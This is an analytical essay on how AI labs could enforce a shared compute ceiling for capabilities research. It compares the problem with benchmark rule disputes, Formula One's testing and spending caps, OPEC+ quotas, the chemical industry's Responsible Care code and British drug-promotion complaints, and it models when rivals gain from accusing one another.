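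No published agreement appears to divide METR's or AISI's time among labs. In the UK, labs still submit their models voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this system but has not ruled out a law. As long as testing is voluntary, a lab may well prefer too few evaluator hours to too many, because evaluators can find things that delay a release. Labs might therefore need a minimum number of hours as well as a maximum. They would also need an exception for dangerous models. For example, an evaluator with a 200-hour limit should be able to exceed it if it finds halfway through that a model can break into real computer systems.

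### Why organisers can enforce what labs can't

| Case | Rule | Detection | Sanctioner | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2015 | Clear number, unclear whether it applied to a person or a team | Server records, possibly after a tip | Academic organisers | Results set aside, request to stay out for a year |
| Arena, private versions | No limit | Study by researchers, several from a competitor | None, since there was no breach | Scores now start as preliminary |
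| Arena, custom Llama 4 | Open to different readings | Questions from users | Arena | Public criticism and a test of the released model |
| MLPerf, before publication | Detailed and in writing | Software, engineers and competitors | Committee in which submitters vote | Correction, move to the open division, or withdrawal |
| METR and AISI | No published ration | Evaluator can count its own hours | Evaluator | It could decline further work |

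In all these cases, the organiser or evaluator controls something the developer wants, so it can enforce limits without winning a lawsuit or collecting a fine. ImageNet's organisers could close their server to Baidu, MLCommons can keep a result off its page, and an evaluator can stop after the agreed number of hours. A developer that wants more than its share has to disguise who it is, as Baidu's team did with its 30 accounts, or persuade the organiser to allow it.

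A lab can exceed a compute ceiling without anyone's permission because it already has the chips. Labs could give an organiser some power to enforce the ceiling by admitting a model to a shared commercial benchmark only if its developer had passed the latest compute audit. An offender would then lose publicity when it launched a new model. Safety evaluators should still test the offender's models.

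## How have other groups of competitors enforced limits on resources?

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs world motor sport, has the same kind of power over Formula One teams as the benchmark hosts have over labs, because no team can race without its permission. It limits how much each team may spend and how much aerodynamic testing each may do in wind tunnels and on computers. The limit on computer simulation, in place since 2014, is probably the closest existing parallel to a compute budget.

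Formula 1 teams first tried to limit themselves, agreeing in 2009 to restrict testing and staff under the resource restriction agreement. Rivals suspected Red Bull of breaking it, and Red Bull and Ferrari left the teams' association in December 2011, during the dispute. The FIA then wrote its own testing limits into the rules for 2014. These limits cut aerodynamic testing to nearly a third of what the teams' agreement had allowed, as alley reported in *F1's new aero restrictions* (2013).

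### How the FIA counts compute

The FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) split the year into six testing periods of between eight and ten weeks. In each period, a team on the standard allowance gets 320 wind-tunnel runs, 80 hours with the wind on, 2,000 new shapes to simulate and 6 million units of compute. The number of units that a simulation uses is

processor cores × hours × clock speed in gigahertz.

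A cluster of 2,000 cores at 3 GHz uses 6,000 units an hour, so the standard allowance lasts 1,000 hours, or about three quarters of an eight-week period.

Labs would have to agree on conversion rates between different chips. The FIA avoids most of this problem by restricting the hardware teams can use. Each team must run its simulations on a declared set of identical conventional processors, of a type that other teams could also get. Teams cannot run them on graphics chips (GPUs), which most labs use to train AI. The FIA plans to allow GPUs from 2028, and will then presumably need a conversion rate too.

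The FIA must also decide which work counts. A simulation uses up a team's allowance, whoever runs it, if it reveals anything about how air flows over a Formula One car and the results reach the team. A team therefore can't avoid the limit by using a subsidiary or a contractor. Dean and Larsen's rule is similar in counting any positive effect on capabilities, but airflow over a racing car is a far narrower subject than making AI more capable. Even so, the FIA needs about ten pages of definitions and exceptions, and these may still leave a gap. The compute limit covers only the program that calculates the airflow, so training an AI model on the results doesn't seem to use up any units.

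Teams report their use within 14 days of the end of each period. They must photograph the wind tunnel at the start of every run and keep the data from every simulation for two years, and inspectors visit occasionally. If a team exceeds a limit, its allowance for the next period is cut by at least ten times the excess. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 runs when its limit is 320 may make only 270 in the next period.

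A ten-for-one penalty deters overuse as long as the FIA catches more than one breach in ten, by the same reasoning as for the chip-hour deductions discussed earlier. Such a harsh ratio would be unfair if the FIA often accused innocent teams, but it can count wind-tunnel runs with hardly any error, whereas an audit of "capabilities R&D" would contain many errors.

The allowance also depends on results. The champions get 70% of the standard amount, and the share rises by five percentage points per place to 115% for tenth place and below. A similar scale might persuade smaller labs to join a compute agreement, although it would give the leader less reason to sign.

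### Red Bull's overspend

Formula One has capped team spending since 2021. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) set the cap at $215 million for a season of up to 24 races, excluding items such as drivers' pay and marketing. An outside firm checks each team's accounts, and the team's chief executive, finance chief, team principal and technical director sign them. A team can complain to the FIA about a rival but gets no vote on the outcome. FIA staff investigate and can settle minor cases, while independent judges decide serious or disputed ones.

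Red Bull was the first team to exceed the cap. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), the team reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, below the limit of £118.0 million. But the FIA found that it had wrongly left out or adjusted another £5.6 million, including catering, bonuses and unused parts. These costs put the team £1,864,000, or 1.6%, over the limit. The FIA acknowledged that the excess would have been 0.37% if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly. It found no sign of dishonesty or deliberate concealment.

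In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its testing allowance for 12 months. Under the current limits, the same cut would reduce a champion's wind-tunnel runs from 224 to 202 per period. The testing cut probably mattered more than the fine, because fines don't count towards the spending cap and a rich owner can pay them without spending less on the car.

Red Bull's rivals had wanted a harsher penalty. BreakingNews.ie's *Red Bull fined more than 6million over breach of F1 financial rules* (2022) reports that Zak Brown, the head of McLaren, wrote to the FIA's president that a financial breach "constitutes cheating". Brown proposed reducing the offender's next cap by twice the overspend and its testing by 20%. After the settlement reduced Red Bull's testing, Laurent Mekies of Ferrari objected that the team could spend the money it saved on other things. Christian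 Horner, who then ran Red Bull, claimed that the reduction would slow its car by up to half a second a lap. All three had obvious reasons to exaggerate, but Mekies' objection seems right. A lab that lost evaluator hours could similarly spend the money it saved on research.

Race results don't settle whether the penalty worked. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, with the testing cut in force for most of the season. It had started with the fastest car and done much of the design work before the settlement, so those wins don't prove that the cut was too small. McLaren won the team championship in 2024, but there is no good way to tell whether Red Bull's lost testing contributed.

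The penalty for Red Bull's 2021 overspend came late. *How the FIA cost cap story unfolded* reports that the FIA announced the overspend on 10 October 2022, the day after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won his second drivers' title. Verstappen kept his first title, which he had won in the season of the breach. According to BreakingNews.ie, the settlement spared Red Bull the risk of losing championship points.

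The FIA has since lowered the threshold for a minor overspend from 5% to 2%. At 2% or more, the judges must deduct points from the season in which the breach took place, so a team can lose a title it has already won. Nobody could take back a lab's gains in the same way, because its researchers would still know what they had learned from the extra compute.

Most breaches since then have been mistakes in paperwork. Until the review of 2024, Red Bull remained the only team to have overspent, according to *FIA announce outcome of cost cap review following breach rumours*. In November 2026 Williams became the second, as *Williams hit with penalty as two teams breach F1 cost cap rules* reports. These are the main team cases:

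| Team and season | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, 2021 | Accounts filed late | $25,000 |
| Aston Martin, 2021 | Inaccurate accounts | $450,000 |
| Red Bull, 2021 | £1,864,000 (1.6%) over, inaccurate accounts | $7 million, 10% less testing |
| Aston Martin, 2024 | Minor procedural breach | No fine |
| Williams, 2025 | £627,000 (0.48%) over, inaccurate accounts | Undisclosed fine, 1.5% less testing |
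| Alpine, 2025 | Inaccurate accounts | Undisclosed fine |

Williams left out the administrative cost of changing its company structure, which it believed the cap did not cover. The FIA attributed Aston Martin's 2024 breach to exceptional circumstances. These penalties roughly follow the pattern of graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in villages. Two small overspends in five seasons is a good record if the FIA found most of the overspends that occurred.

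Formula 1's cost cap has critics, including James Vowles, the head of Williams. Fakti.bg's *Two teams breached Formula 1 financial rules* reports his view that identical limits can entrench the leaders, because smaller teams aren't allowed to invest enough to catch up. Gazzetta's *Williams και Alpine παραβίασαν το cost cap* adds that he called for changes in October, a month before his own team was penalised. AI labs that are behind would probably raise the same objection to a shared limit.

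AI labs resemble Formula One teams in that they are few, spend most of their money on development, and would argue about which category a cost belongs in. But labs have no equivalent of the FIA, which governs Formula One. A team that doesn't pay a fine on time automatically loses the right to race until it does, whereas no private body can stop a lab from training or selling a model. Rivals can also see a team's progress on the track every other week, while a lab can keep its best model for internal use. The most important difference is that Formula One starts a new championship every spring, so a team that cheats and wins one title still has to race the others the next year under the same rules. It may not be possible for labs to start again after one of them has built self-improving AI.

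### Oil producers punish one another

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and its partners, together called OPEC+, agree on production quotas to keep the oil price up. They have no equivalent of the FIA. The members are sovereign states, so nobody can fine them or inspect their accounts. The group uses outside firms' estimates of each country's output, because members have a reason to understate their own. If a country overproduces, the others can urge it to stop, ask it to compensate by producing less later, or pump more oil themselves. Only a country with spare capacity can pump much more, and Saudi Arabia has the most spare capacity.

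Saudi Arabia used its spare production capacity in March 2020. The pandemic was reducing demand for oil, and OPEC proposed deeper production cuts, but Russia refused. Within days, Saudi Arabia offered its customers large discounts and announced that it would raise production to more than 12 million barrels a day. The price of Brent crude fell by about a quarter in one day. Five weeks later, Russia and Saudi Arabia agreed with the other OPEC+ members on a record cut of 9.7 million barrels a day.

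Many analysts thought that Saudi Arabia wanted to punish Russia and force it back to negotiations. The Saudi energy minister said instead that Russia had been the first to declare everyone free to pump, and that countries had then raised production to make up for lost income. Russia had refused a new quota rather than cheated on an existing one, so this case doesn't show that flooding the market stops cheating. It does show that flooding the market can bring a reluctant partner back to negotiations, although the collapse in demand would also have pushed both countries towards a deal.

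The 2025 dispute involved actual overproduction. Kazakhstan and Iraq had been exceeding their quotas for months when eight members, led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, began to raise production in April. They soon sped up, and by the end of the year their increases came to 2.9 million barrels a day (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). Their official reason was that the market was healthy. Some analysts thought Saudi Arabia was trying to discipline the overproducers. Others thought the aim was to win back customers from American producers, or to please President Trump, who wanted cheaper oil. A country can have all of these motives at once, which makes it hard for an overproducer to know how to end the punishment.

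A rough calculation shows how poorly this kind of punishment is aimed. Between March 2025 and early 2026, Saudi Arabia's quota rose from about 9.0 to 10.1 million barrels a day. Suppose that the extra oil from all members lowered the price from $70 to $60 a barrel. Before production costs, the results would be:

| | Before | After | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia (raises output)** | 9.0 million barrels at $70 | 10.1 million at $60 | −4% |
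| **A member that complies and has no spare capacity** | 1.0 million at $70 | 1.0 million at $60 | −14% |
| **Kazakhstan (overproduces)** | 1.47 million (its quota) at $70 | 1.76 million at $60 | +3% |

The prices are invented, but the volumes for the two named countries are close to the real ones. Kazakhstan would still earn slightly more than if everyone had kept to the original quotas, and the innocent member would lose the most. Lab C also lost the most in the earlier example, when lab B matched lab A's breach.

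### Promises to make up for it later

OPEC+ also asks overproducers to compensate by producing less than their quotas later. The plans published in January 2026 covered all excess production since January 2024. According to Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), Kazakhstan was to produce 131,000 barrels a day below its quota in December 2025, rising to 669,000 below by May. In February and March, its quota was 1,569,000 barrels a day, and it promised to produce 569,000 less than that, or 1,000,000.

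That was never very likely. Oilreview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026) puts Kazakhstan's output at 1.76 million barrels a day in November 2025, so the country would have had to cut production by 43% within three months. A consortium led by the American company Chevron had just expanded Kazakhstan's Tengiz oil field. In October, the country's energy minister had said it was doing all it could but couldn't yet fully keep to the schedule.

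Output fell to 1.52 million barrels a day in December, but only because a drone attack had damaged an export terminal and winter storms had disrupted loading. Anyone who looked only at the production figures might have mistaken this for compliance. An auditor of a compute budget could make the same mistake if the share of a lab's compute going to research fell because a data centre had broken down.

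An OPEC+ member that exceeds its production quota is supposed to make up for each extra barrel by cutting one barrel later, but nobody enforces this. A member that falls behind on its plan submits a new one with larger cuts later on, so the cuts it owes can keep growing for as long as it stays in the group. In Formula One, by contrast, the FIA takes away ten wind-tunnel runs for every extra run a team uses, and it can keep a team from racing if the team objects.

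Fighting between the US and Iran then disrupted this arrangement in 2026. It cut oil exports from the Gulf and at times pushed the price above $100 a barrel. Mosregtoday's *Дефицит, волатильность и компенсации* reports that no compensation plans have come out since, and that Kazakhstan's excess production had even eased the shortage slightly. With oil in short supply, there was little reason to punish a country for overproducing.

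OPEC+ members still disagree about how large their quotas should be. The United Arab Emirates left in 2026 after years of complaining that its quota was too low (The Straits Times, *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged*, 2026), and Iraq has warned that it may follow. OPEC+ commissioned a review of how much each member could produce, to help set new quotas in 2027. Iraq and Kazakhstan challenged their figures as too low, and in late November the group was leaning towards leaving its targets unchanged for another three months. Labs would face similar disputes if they set ceilings in chip-hours based on each lab's capacity. A ceiling set as a share of each lab's compute would avoid this dispute, but it would favour whichever lab has the most chips.

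Labs resemble OPEC members more than Formula One teams in that any of them could leave an agreement and carry on producing. But oil is much easier to monitor than research, because it leaves a country by pipeline or in tankers that outsiders can track. Other producers can also punish an offender within days by adding supply, which lowers the price it gets. A lab that raced ahead to punish a rival might need months to produce a model good enough to take that rival's customers. Oil producers have also been dealing with one another since OPEC was founded in 1960. After the five-week price war of 2020, they could return to their quotas with roughly the same reserves as before, whereas labs couldn't undo what they had learned from five weeks of unrestricted research.

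### A code without sanctions

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to a set of principles and adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

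At first, members reported their own progress to the association. The association didn't publish individual companies' results or require outside audits, and during the first decade it expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether that happened by comparing members with other US chemical companies, using data up to 1996. US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and type. They could then see whether a company was improving faster or slower than similar ones.

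Members were dirtier than comparable companies before joining, and they improved more slowly afterward. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The industry as a whole did get cleaner, and the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

Such a comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. A company with rising pollution might join because it expects trouble. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this as adverse selection, meaning that a voluntary scheme attracts the companies with the most to hide. Adverse selection is a different problem from free riding after joining, but an agreement without checks is open to both.

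In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies that tried to correct for who joined. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but reduced accidents by more than two thirds. Both studies covered 1988 to 2001, so the same code, without sanctions, seems to have worked for accidents but not for pollution.

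The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A manager who learns from the code how to prevent an explosion has good reason to do so. Labs might therefore need little supervision to follow a voluntary code on protecting their models from theft. A ceiling on capabilities R&D is more like the pollution rules, because labs would be giving up something valuable mainly for the benefit of others.

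The association changed the programme after this criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added compulsory security rules with outside verification. It later required outside certification of the management system too. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He thinks effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, along with impartial checks, often by third parties.

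The studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end before certification took hold, so they can't show whether it helped. Some evidence comes from a similar scheme, ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that US plants certified under ISO 14001 complied with air pollution law better than comparable uncertified plants. But that law already carried penalties, so the audits may have worked partly because a plant that ignored them risked a fine.

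The labs have much in common with the chemical companies of 1990. One lab's accident can damage the reputation of all of them, and each decides for itself how seriously to take its safety commitments. The labs also have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which could write a code and expel members but couldn't stop them from building models. Chemical companies, like oil producers, compete year after year without a final winner.

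King and Lenox could measure the failure of Responsible Care only because a law passed after Bhopal made every large plant report its toxic releases, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. No law requires labs to publish how much compute they use for capabilities R&D, so a voluntary ceiling could fail in the same way for a decade without anyone outside the labs being able to show it.

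## What goes wrong when the punishers compete with the offender?

A ceiling with penalties works only if somebody finds and reports the breaches. The offender's rivals are well placed to do this, because they know the technology and lose customers when another lab cheats. But they also win customers when a panel penalises another lab, and they win just as many whether or not that lab exceeded its ceiling.

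### When does it pay to accuse a rival?

Suppose a panel can impose a $1 billion penalty on a lab, and the penalty drives away enough customers to earn the rival lab that accused it an extra $100 million. Preparing the accusation costs the rival $20 million. If every accusation succeeds, the rival makes a profit of $80 million whether or not the accused lab has done anything wrong. If an accusation succeeds with probability s, the rival's expected profit is $(100s − 20) million, so accusing is profitable on average whenever s is above 20%.

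Now suppose the accuser must deposit a $200 million bond and forfeits it if the accusation fails. Accusing then pays only if

100s − 20 − 200(1 − s) > 0,

which means that s must be above 220/300, or about 73%. In general, if the accuser gains g from a penalty, spends k on the accusation and risks a bond of B, accusing pays when s > (k + B)/(g + B).

The bond discourages weak accusations, including some true ones. A lab with good reason to think that a rival is renting hidden chips may still have only an even chance of proving it, and would then lose $70 million on average by making the accusation. The panel could instead keep the bond only when it finds an accusation baseless, and return it when the evidence is inconclusive. A lab with a 50% chance of success, a 45% chance of an inconclusive result and a 5% chance of a baseless finding would then gain $20 million on average. A lab that accuses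 a rival it knows to be innocent might face chances of 5%, 35% and 60%, and would lose $135 million on average.

The bond also has to rise with the accuser's gain. To keep the threshold at 73%, the original version of the bond would have to be $7.5 million if a penalty earned the accuser $30 million, and $1.3 billion if it earned $500 million. Only the accuser has a good idea of its own gain, and it has no reason to tell the panel. A fixed bond of $200 million would deter small labs from making accusations. A company with revenue of $500 million can hardly stake 40% of it on an accusation, so large labs could accuse small ones with little fear of being accused in return.

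Even a failed accusation may earn the accuser money, because customers hesitate to sign contracts with a lab under investigation. If the accuser earns $30 million this way, it still makes a $10 million profit on an accusation certain to fail when there is no bond. The panel could remove most of this gain by keeping accusations confidential until it rules, as MLPerf does with objections to benchmark results.

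It should also not order a full new audit whenever a rival asks for one. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false positive and four rivals each demand one, a compliant lab has about a 19% chance of at least one wrongful finding. When a rival makes an accusation, the auditor should instead examine the particular jobs or contracts it concerns.

How much a rival gains depends on the kind of penalty. An offender that pays a cash fine may lose few customers, whereas a deep cut in its research compute delays its next model and gives competitors months to win over its customers. A lab that cares mainly about winning the race responds only to penalties that slow it down, and those are the penalties its rivals would most like. This is a strong reason to fix the scale of penalties in advance and give rivals no say in how the panel applies it.

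### When nobody accuses anybody

A lab that accuses a rival can expect the rival to look for grounds to accuse it in return. In the example, a successful accusation earns the accuser $100 million, while a successful counter-accusation costs it the full $1 billion. Even if its own accusation is certain to succeed, an 8% chance of a successful counter-accusation wipes out the $80 million profit. A lab that is itself at 22% when the ceiling is 20% faces a much greater risk than that, and even a lab that has complied faces a 5% chance of a false positive, which cuts its expected profit from $80 million to $30 million.

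So labs that are all near the limit may well not accuse one another. Silence may be the more likely failure when penalties are large, because the accused bears the whole penalty and the accuser collects only a fraction of it. A lab would also save the $20 million by waiting for someone else to accuse, another case of second-order free riding. A bond gives a lab with uncertain evidence more reason to stay silent. It also discourages weak counter-accusations, although an angry lab might make one even if it expected to lose money.

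Labs could overlook one another's breaches without ever discussing it. The conditions that help a small group of competitors maintain a ceiling, such as long dealings and quick retaliation, also help them stay silent about breaches. Each lab knows that after the first accusation, the others would stop overlooking its own breaches.

The best protection is an auditor that checks every lab on a schedule and refers breaches to the panel whether or not anyone complains. But the labs still write the rules and pay the auditor. If all of them are at 22%, they can agree to define safety research more broadly, and all will be at 19% in next quarter's audit. Employees and outsiders therefore need a way to complain too.

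### Rules that cost rivals more

Competitors can also hurt one another through the rules. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain why a firm may prefer to raise its rivals' costs rather than undercut their prices. A firm that sells below cost loses money at once and can only hope to recover it after its rivals have left the market. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output straight away, so it can charge more or sell more even if none of them leaves. It also doesn't need more money than its rivals. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and government regulation among the possible tools, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

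Their model has one large firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. Raising the small firms' costs pays if the price that the large firm can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Let f be the small firms' share of the market, η the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%, and ε the percentage by which customers then cut their purchases. If a rule adds Δc to the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit, and the large firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by

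Δp = Δc · fη/(fη + ε).

For example, suppose small labs have 40% of the market and η and ε are both 1. A record-keeping rule adds $1.00 per unit to the small labs' costs and 10 cents to the large lab's. The price rises by 0.4/1.4, or about 29 cents. The large lab earns 19 cents more per unit, while the small labs earn 71 cents less. If customers had no alternative and didn't cut their purchases, the price would rise by the full dollar and the large lab would gain 90 cents per unit.

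Salop and Scheffman mention a case from American mining that the economist Oliver Williamson analysed in 1968. An industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for everyone, but it hurt small producers more because they relied more on labour. Large producers could therefore profit from paying their own workers more.

The model fits some of the costs of a compute agreement better than others. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. An auditor's fee is mostly a fixed cost, so it wouldn't raise prices directly, but it could still push small labs out or stop new ones from entering. A fee of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million.

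A floor on compute for outside users could be harsher still. A lab with many customers can meet a 70% floor by serving existing demand. A start-up with a research team and no product would have to find customers first or leave most of its chips idle. The start-up might be less dangerous than the large lab and still be the only one that couldn't comply.

*The “Safety” Cartel* raises a similar worry about the safety thresholds labs already discuss with one another. A company that helps set the threshold for a class of models can influence when a competitor's model clears it. The article also cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives members of a security consortium exclusive access to a powerful model. Because membership of such a group has commercial value as well as a safety purpose, excluding a company has both too.

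The remedy is to charge fees in proportion to compute, exempt the smallest developers, and give small labs and customers votes on the rules. But a large lab could finance research at an exempt lab, and the exemption would need an upper limit that fast-growing labs might soon reach. Small labs also have their own interests, and would probably vote for a low ceiling on the leading labs whether or not it improved safety.

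A rule could be harmful even if every lab supported it. Salop and Scheffman show that an industry can profit from costs that fall equally on all its members if newcomers can't easily enter and customers won't easily go without its product. A ceiling on research might therefore increase the labs' profits as well as make them safer.

### Trade secrets

An audit log shows which experiments a lab ran, how large they were, and which ones it dropped. A competitor could save months by reading it. If labs could inspect one another's logs after an accusation, some would make accusations just to see the logs.

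The remedy is the compromise suggested earlier, in which only the auditor reads the logs and rivals see little more than the share and the verdict. The auditor's staff should also have to wait, say, a year before joining a rival. Even so, some secrets would leak. If the published share jumps from 12% to 19%, competitors can infer that a large project has begun. An auditor who has seen a new training method at one lab may also reveal it by asking another lab whether it does anything similar.

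### "Our competitors made this up"

The less the auditor publishes, the easier it is for an offender to dismiss a fair finding as a commercial attack, and outsiders would have some reason to believe the offender. Suppose they think that one lab in five is over its ceiling, and that rivals accuse 60% of offenders and 30% of compliant labs. An accused lab then has a 33% chance of being guilty. If requiring accusers to post a bond reduced these rates to 40% and 2%, that chance would rise to 83%. Fewer offenders would be accused, but the remaining accusations would be much more believable.

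Critics already suspect commercial motives behind the labs' plans to work together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) presents the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". An offender could quote such criticism in its defence, even if its chip logs plainly showed the breach.

A finding against a lab is most credible when it doesn't depend on a rival's word. If a scheduled audit discovers the breach and a panel with no competitors on it publishes its reasons, the offender has to explain the chip-hours it used. It can still claim that the panel is biased, especially if the other labs pay for it. Publishing the evidence would be the most convincing reply, but it would expose the trade secrets that the auditor promised to protect. The panel could instead let a second auditor, chosen by the accused lab from an agreed list, read the same records and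 state publicly whether it reaches the same figure.

### Owners and suppliers on both sides

Excluding the labs from the panel wouldn't remove every commercial interest, because a few large companies own parts of several labs and supply their chips. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. The table lists some other ties that the companies announced in 2025.

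| Company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Owns about 27%, shares its revenue, sells it cloud computing | Announced an investment of up to $5 billion and a $30 billion cloud contract |
| **Amazon** | Agreed to sell it $38 billion of cloud computing | Owns a stake, supplies chips and cloud computing |
| **Google** | Sells it cloud computing, competes with it | Owns a stake, supplies chips, competes with it |
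| **Nvidia** | Sells it chips, announced a plan to invest | Announced an investment of up to $10 billion, sells it chips |

These ownership ties could bias a decision either way. If a $1 billion penalty lowers OpenAI's value by the same amount, a shareholder with 27% loses $270 million and will prefer leniency. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and a stake that size would lose $140 million if Anthropic paid such a penalty. But Google would gain overall if Anthropic's former customers brought it more than $140 million in profit. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which effect was larger.

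Investors who own stakes in both labs may also help. In the two-lab example, a lone breach shifts business worth 4 from one lab to the other and leaves each lab with a loss of 3 from added risk. An investor with equal stakes in both gains nothing from the shift in business and bears its share of the combined loss of 6, so it should want both labs to keep to the ceiling. But it would also welcome a ceiling that raised prices and did little for safety.

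An agreement could require everyone involved to disclose their stakes and supply contracts, and keep companies with large stakes or contracts off the panel. The panel would decide when a cloud supplier suspends service, and to whom. A supplier could still quietly send new chips to its favourite lab first. The rules would also exclude much of the relevant expertise, since most companies that understand large training runs have ties to a lab. Even an academic may own shares through a pension fund. *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the seven largest technology companies make up about 35% of the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares. The rules would therefore have to ignore small indirect holdings.

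### What happens when drug companies report one another?

The British pharmaceutical industry has let competitors report one another for decades. Its trade association, the ABPI, introduced a code in 1958 on how companies may promote prescription medicines. The ABPI also set up a separately staffed body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which has handled complaints since 1993. Anyone can complain, including doctors, employees and rival companies.

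Rival companies used to make a much larger share of the complaints than they do now. The Pharma Letter reported that companies made 48 of the 102 complaints in 1996, outnumbering health professionals for the first time, for "no apparent reason". Health professionals were ahead again in the first half of 1997. By 2007, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, companies made only 28 of 127 complaints. The later figures in this table come from the PMCPA's *2015 Annual report*, *2021 Annual Report* and *Annual Report 2025*.

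| Year | Complaints | From rival companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 102 | 48 | 47% |
| 2007 | 127 | 28 | 22% |
| 2015 | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| 2019 | 132 | 13 | 10% |
| 2020 | 148 | 5 | 3% |
| 2021 | 143 | 8 | 6% |
| 2025 | 192 | 10 | 5% |

The 2025 figure excludes 70 complaints about clinics, influencers and others outside the code. The PMCPA has changed how it counts complaints it rejects early, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Nine of the 100 cases it took forward in 2025 came from rivals.

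The reports don't give a cause for this decline. Mutual leniency is one possible explanation, but companies may also have become more careful, or may be advertising less. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, found that the number of journal advertisements aimed at Swedish health professionals fell by more than two thirds between 2004 and 2012. Companies must also try to settle a dispute with each other before they complain, and a successful settlement leaves no public ruling. Settling privately saves time, but it would also let two offenders agree to drop their complaints against each other.

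There is better evidence that competitors miss many violations or choose not to report them. Zetterqvist and colleagues compared Britain with Sweden from 2004 to 2012. Rivals made about the same share of complaints in both countries, 26% and 28%. But Swedish companies had to send copies of much of their advertising to the industry's own examiner, who started 430 of the 916 Swedish cases after checking material himself. In Britain, such checks led to two of 933 cases. The Swedish checks also uncovered 44% of the cases that the Swedish bodies treated as most serious. An auditor for a compute budget should therefore do most of the checking itself.

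The best available figure for how often competitors' complaints are upheld comes from Canada. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* covers two codes over ten years, during which competitors made 40 of the 47 complaints. Reviewers upheld 71.1% of the 114 allegations under one code and none of the six complaints under the other. The PMCPA doesn't break down its rulings by type of complainant. Across all complainants, it found at least one breach in 58% of the cases it took forward from 2024 and upheld 35% of the individual allegations.

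At least 34 of the 41 complaints under the first Canadian code must have come from competitors, so most of their allegations were probably sound. Competitors don't seem to have used the system mainly for harassment. But the complaints were about advertisements that anyone could read. A lab that accuses a rival of hiding compute would usually know much less, and would probably be wrong more often.

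### Rivals can supply evidence without judging

British drug companies can accuse one another, but at least two of the PMCPA's staff make the first ruling on each complaint, and the colleague who prepared the case can't be one of them. Either side can appeal to a board with a legally qualified chair, up to eight other independent members and up to eight industry executives. The independent members must outnumber the executives in every case. The trade association appoints the whole board, including the chair, after consulting the state medicines regulator on the independent members.

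Companies appealed 35 of the PMCPA's rulings against them from 2024 and won 18 of those appeals. The PMCPA emphasizes that the parties accepted 98% of its rulings or lost their appeals, but most of those rulings never came before the appeal board. Labs would also need a right of appeal, and much faster decisions. The average British case took about ten weeks in 2015, while complaints received in 2024 took an average of a year.

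A member company also pays if its complaint fails. In 2025 the charge was £5,000 for each matter on which the complaint failed, or £13,000 after a failed appeal. A company in breach pays on the same scale, while complainants from outside the industry pay nothing. All the money goes towards running the system, so no company collects a fine from its rival.

These charges are far too small to deter either kind of misconduct. If stopping a rival's misleading campaign were worth only £50,000 to the accuser, a £5,000 charge would discourage only complaints with less than about a 9% chance of success. Zetterqvist and colleagues estimated that the charges companies paid each year from 2009 to 2012 came to 0.005% of British drug sales. They concluded that self-regulation had failed to deter frequent and sometimes serious violations. Seven companies had each committed more than ten serious violations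 across the two countries. The British procedure is therefore a useful example for a compute agreement, but the agreement would need larger penalties to deter misconduct.

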